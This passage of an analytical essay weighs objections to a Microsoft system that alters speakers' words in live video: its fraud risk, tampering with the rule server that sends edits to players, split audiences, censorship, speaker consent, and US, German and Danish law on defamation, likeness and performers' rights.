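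Microsoft's system would be a poor tool for most of these crimes. A fraudster on a video call wants to answer questions immediately in someone else's voice. The system only alters words that person is actually speaking, and its delay before every reply would make the victim suspicious. Fraudsters may not need live tools. In the best-known case, the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million in 2024, and Hong Kong police believed the criminals had prepared the video of the fake colleagues in advance.

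Microsoft's system would suit fake broadcasts better. In October 2025, a YouTube channel streamed a deepfake of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoting a cryptocurrency scheme while he was giving a keynote speech. At one point nearly 100,000 people were watching it, several times the audience of the real speech on YouTube. With a system like Microsoft's, the fraudsters could have rebroadcast the real keynote a few seconds late and changed only one sentence, to announce a giveaway and a web address. A suspicious viewer who checked the stream against news reports would have found that nearly everything matched. This would make the fraud more effective, though perhaps not by much, since the crude version already attracted so many people.

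### If the trusted player does the editing

The abuse argument is much stronger when the editing software is part of a player that people already trust. With an ordinary deepfake, an attacker has to lure the victim to a false account, call or channel, and the victim can protect themselves by going to the official one. Going to the official channel doesn't help if the broadcast arrives intact and the player then changes it.

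Suppose an election official says in a live interview, "Polls close at eight." An attacker who has gained access to the server that sends editing rules to the players adds a rule that replaces "eight" with "six" for viewers over 65 in one city. Each player already has its viewer's age and location and is designed to make and hide such edits, so the attacker needs no deepfake skills. Journalists elsewhere hear "eight", so they don't know a correction is needed.

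Breaking into such a server would be difficult, and a company could require several employees to approve each new rule. But attackers have got into trusted software before. In 2020, SolarWinds, a maker of network software, unknowingly sent an update containing malicious code to about 18,000 customers. An insider could also add a rule, or a government with power over the company could order it to add one.

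The system therefore adds little for ordinary fraud. The greater danger is a targeted change to an authentic broadcast, which existing deepfake tools don't offer. That danger arises only if the system is widely used and can change meaningful words, so it is a reason to keep powerful edits out of a mass-market player, not to oppose removing "um".

### Two viewers of one speech

IBTimes UK warns in its standfirst that different viewers could get "different versions of the same speech", and 环球网 expresses concern about "定制化信息茧房", or made-to-order information cocoons. The argument is that viewers of the same event would hear different words, which would damage public debate because a society needs a shared record of what public figures say.

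Viewers could get many different versions of the same speech. Ten rules that can each be on or off allow up to 2^10, or 1,024, versions of a speech that triggers all of them. Most would differ only in ways that don't matter to politics, such as whether the speaker said "um".

The best reply is that audiences have never all received the same version of an event. People watching the same summit hear different interpreters, read different subtitles, and later see different excerpts on the news. Some evidence also suggests that differences in what people see matter less than critics fear. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues cut how much Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third for three months around the 2020 US election. More than 23,000 people took part, and the change had no measurable effect on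 how polarised their attitudes were.

But that experiment changed which posts people saw without altering their content. Two people who follow different news sources can still look up the same quotation and argue about it. In May 2018, millions of people disagreed over whether a short recording said "Yanny" or "Laurel". They could establish that it was a recording of "laurel" because everyone was playing the same file. If each person's phone had edited the file to suit its owner, playing it again would only have made both sides more certain.

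Comparing four hypothetical versions of the crime-figure edit from the debate can test whether invisibility is the deciding factor. In each, the candidate says crime has "doubled" and some viewers hear "risen by 10%".

| | Everyone gets the edit | Only some viewers get it |
|---|---|---|
| **Marked** | Viewers can look up the original | Viewers can explain why their versions differ |
| **Hidden** | Viewers share a false record until a witness objects | Each side thinks the other is mistaken or lying |

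Marking the edit removes most of the harm in both columns, so much of that harm comes from viewers not knowing about the edit. Tailoring a hidden edit to each viewer makes it worse, because fewer people can notice it. Tailoring alone is mostly harmless, as interpreters and subtitles show.

Marks wouldn't fix everything, because people ignore symbols that appear often, and a viewer who sees that a word has changed may not look up the original. Viewers would still need marks for changes they chose themselves, because someone who switched on a filter two years ago could easily forget it. The argument about divided audiences is therefore a good objection to hidden changes to what a speaker claims, but not to marked translations or most trivial edits.

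### Who sets the filter

Removing "offensive" or "inappropriate" words sounds like censorship, and TechSpot says the system could "censor" profanity. Censorship normally means that someone with power decides what others may say or hear. Calling the system censorship therefore assumes that it would suppress words and that someone other than the viewer would choose which ones.

The objection fails when viewers choose the words themselves, because the speaker can still speak and everybody else can still listen. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of unwanted post in *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), when it upheld a law that let householders make a company stop sending them advertisements they considered sexually provocative. A parent who filters a young child's feed is deciding for somebody else, but few people object to that.

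Five years earlier, in *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, the court had struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign "communist political propaganda" until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Returning a card takes little effort, but the court still found that the government could not make people ask for the material. Under the two cases, a person may refuse speech, but the state may not refuse it for them and leave them to object.

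The First Amendment restricts only the government, so a company's default isn't subject to the same constitutional rule, but it can still greatly affect what people hear. In 2014, the British regulator Ofcom reported that fewer than one in ten new customers of BT, Sky and Virgin Media had turned on the companies' free internet filters when asked to choose. Sky later began switching its filter on automatically unless customers objected, and found that about six in ten kept it. Many of them may have been happy with it and others may never have got round to changing it, but either way Sky had made most of the decision for them.

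A default made for one country can also affect people in another. In 2022, the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, failed to suggest some names that are politically sensitive in China, even to users in the United States and Canada. Microsoft blamed a technical error, which it said it had fixed. If so, Bing censored suggestions for North Americans without anyone intending it.

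Employers have even more power over individuals, because workers who refuse a filter can put their jobs at risk. The Intercept reported in 2022 that Amazon had considered blocking words such as "union" and "restrooms" on a planned messaging app for staff. Amazon said it had not approved the plan. Software that edited live meetings could apply a similar list, so that employees would not hear the key word in a colleague's complaint.

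A government could do the most damage with Microsoft's system, because it could secretly make its critics appear to support it. If an activist said live, "The police fired on peaceful marchers," a censor could change the sentence to "The police protected peaceful marchers," in the activist's own voice. Muting would only silence the activist, and viewers would guess why. The old warning that a state might bleep out "Tibet" was only about removing words.

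US law offers one narrow protection, Section 315 of the Communications Act, which forbids licensed broadcasters from censoring a candidate who uses their station, for example in a campaign advertisement. But the rule generally doesn't apply to news interviews or to debates that qualify as news events, and it was written for stations rather than for a video player on a viewer's phone.

The censorship objection is therefore about who controls the changes. It is weak if viewers turn the feature on themselves, but becomes much stronger if someone else sets a rule that they can't find.

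### The speaker's consent

The objection about consent is that people should have a say over words presented as their own, and that the edit wrongs the speaker in Microsoft's system, who hasn't agreed to the new words. Telling viewers about the edits and letting them choose could meet every earlier objection but not this one, because the speaker might object even if every viewer had asked for the change.

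Defenders can reply that nobody fully controls how others present their speech, and that anyone who speaks at a public event accepts some loss of control. Newspapers, for example, shorten quotations and correct grammar without saying so, and interpreters choose words that the speaker might not have chosen.

That reply works for a translation or a removed "um", but less well for a new claim. A speaker can also identify a newspaper editor and ask for a correction, whereas the software's edit may exist only for a few seconds on one stranger's phone. Readers know that other people have handled a printed quotation, and they trust a moving face and a familiar voice more.

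Speakers may also not have implicitly agreed to the changes Microsoft could now make. A politician who gave a television interview in 2015 expected it to be cut, but had no reason to expect their words to be replaced with others in their own voice.

Asking permission is practical in many settings, and Microsoft already does it before Interpreter imitates a speaker's voice in Teams. A conference could ask its speakers which changes they accept, such as translation but not rewording, and attach their answers to the feed so that the video player applies them. This would be harder with a passer-by in a live news report, or in a debate where one candidate accepts edits and the other doesn't. The safest default for people who haven't been asked would be to leave their words unchanged and put any translation in subtitles or a clearly different voice.

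### What defamation law offers

A speaker who objects could turn first to defamation law, which covers false statements that damage a person's reputation and can include invented quotations. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a psychoanalyst complained that a journalist had quoted him as saying things he never said. The US Supreme Court held that deliberately altering a quotation amounts to a knowing falsehood only if the change materially affects the meaning. Public figures have to meet this test because they must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored its falsity.

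By that test, deleting "um" is safe, but replacing the racial slur that a woman quoted at an inquiry with "an idiot" is not, because the new words are materially different and could make her look like an unreliable witness. Defamation law protects reputation rather than accuracy, so the candidate whose false crime figure the software corrected would probably have no case. The new words are not the candidate's, but they make the candidate look better informed.

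It is also unclear whom the woman would sue. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects a company from liability for what other people post through its online service. That protection would probably be weaker here, because the company's own software generated the offending words. The company might answer that it did not know what the software would produce in any particular case, which makes fault harder to prove.

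German law gives speakers more protection. In 1980 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in favour of the novelist Heinrich Böll, whom a television commentator had misquoted. The court held that freedom of expression doesn't protect a false quotation, because a quotation makes the speaker a witness against themselves. That reasoning fits an edited broadcast even better than a misquotation, since viewers also see and hear the speaker appear to say the words.

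### Likeness laws in the United States and Denmark

Likeness laws let people control certain uses of their face or voice. In the United States, these laws vary by state and mostly cover commercial uses. California's main statute covers the use of a person's voice or likeness on products or in advertising. It exempts news, public affairs and sports broadcasts, so it would not cover many of the events Microsoft has in mind. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, expressly covers simulated voices. It also applies to companies that offer tools whose primary purpose is to imitate particular people without permission, though Microsoft could argue that its tool has a different purpose.

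The NO FAKES Act would create a national right. Members of both houses of Congress reintroduced the bill in April 2025, less than three weeks before Microsoft filed its application. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that Congress had passed it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill requires permission for a "digital replica", a highly realistic computer-generated version of a person's voice or appearance. A recording in which the person really appeared counts only if someone has materially altered the "fundamental character" of the performance or appearance. Replacing one swear word surely doesn't do that. Translating a whole lecture into French might, even though the speaker's claims stay the same. The crime figure is harder to classify, because changing that one phrase alters the candidate's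 main argument. The wording seems to suit fake songs and fake film roles better than small edits to real speech. The bill also has exceptions for some news and documentary uses.

In 2025 Denmark's government proposed a broader change to copyright law that would let people object when others publicly share realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice without their consent. The change was originally due to take effect on 31 March 2026. The right would last for 50 years after the person's death, with exceptions for satire and parody. It would not depend on fame, commercial use or damage to reputation, so it appears to cover both the candidate and the woman at the inquiry.

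The Danish proposal still applies only to imitations made available to the public. A broadcaster that sent out an edited feed would meet that condition. If a phone alters the feed only for its owner, the altered version probably isn't public until the owner posts a clip. Legislators wrote these rules to stop people spreading fakes, but a fake made separately on each viewer's device can reach every viewer without anyone spreading it.

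### Actors, singers and comedians

Performers have some extra rights, which matter because Mark lists concerts, films and awards shows among the application's uses. British law lets performers object if someone broadcasts their live performance with changes that harm their reputation. A comedian could argue that the software had spoiled the jokes by shortening the pauses. The right has exceptions for reporting current events and for normal editorial practice. A person answering questions in an interview is unlikely to count as a performer, but someone reading a written speech might, since the law covers readings of literary works.

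American performers rely more on contracts. The agreement that ended the Hollywood actors' strike in 2023 requires studios to get an actor's consent for many digital alterations to a performance. Exceptions include changes needed for a film's rating and adjustments to lip movements in foreign-language versions. The actors thus accepted two of the uses in Microsoft's application, but in a deal negotiated with known employers. A speaker at a public meeting has no union or contract that covers changes made on a viewer's phone.

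All these rights are hard to use in practice because the woman at the inquiry can sue only if she finds out that her evidence was edited. If she watched the broadcast on a device with a different profile, she would hear her own words. To discover the edit, she would need a viewer who had received the altered version, kept a copy, and had some reason to compare it with the original.
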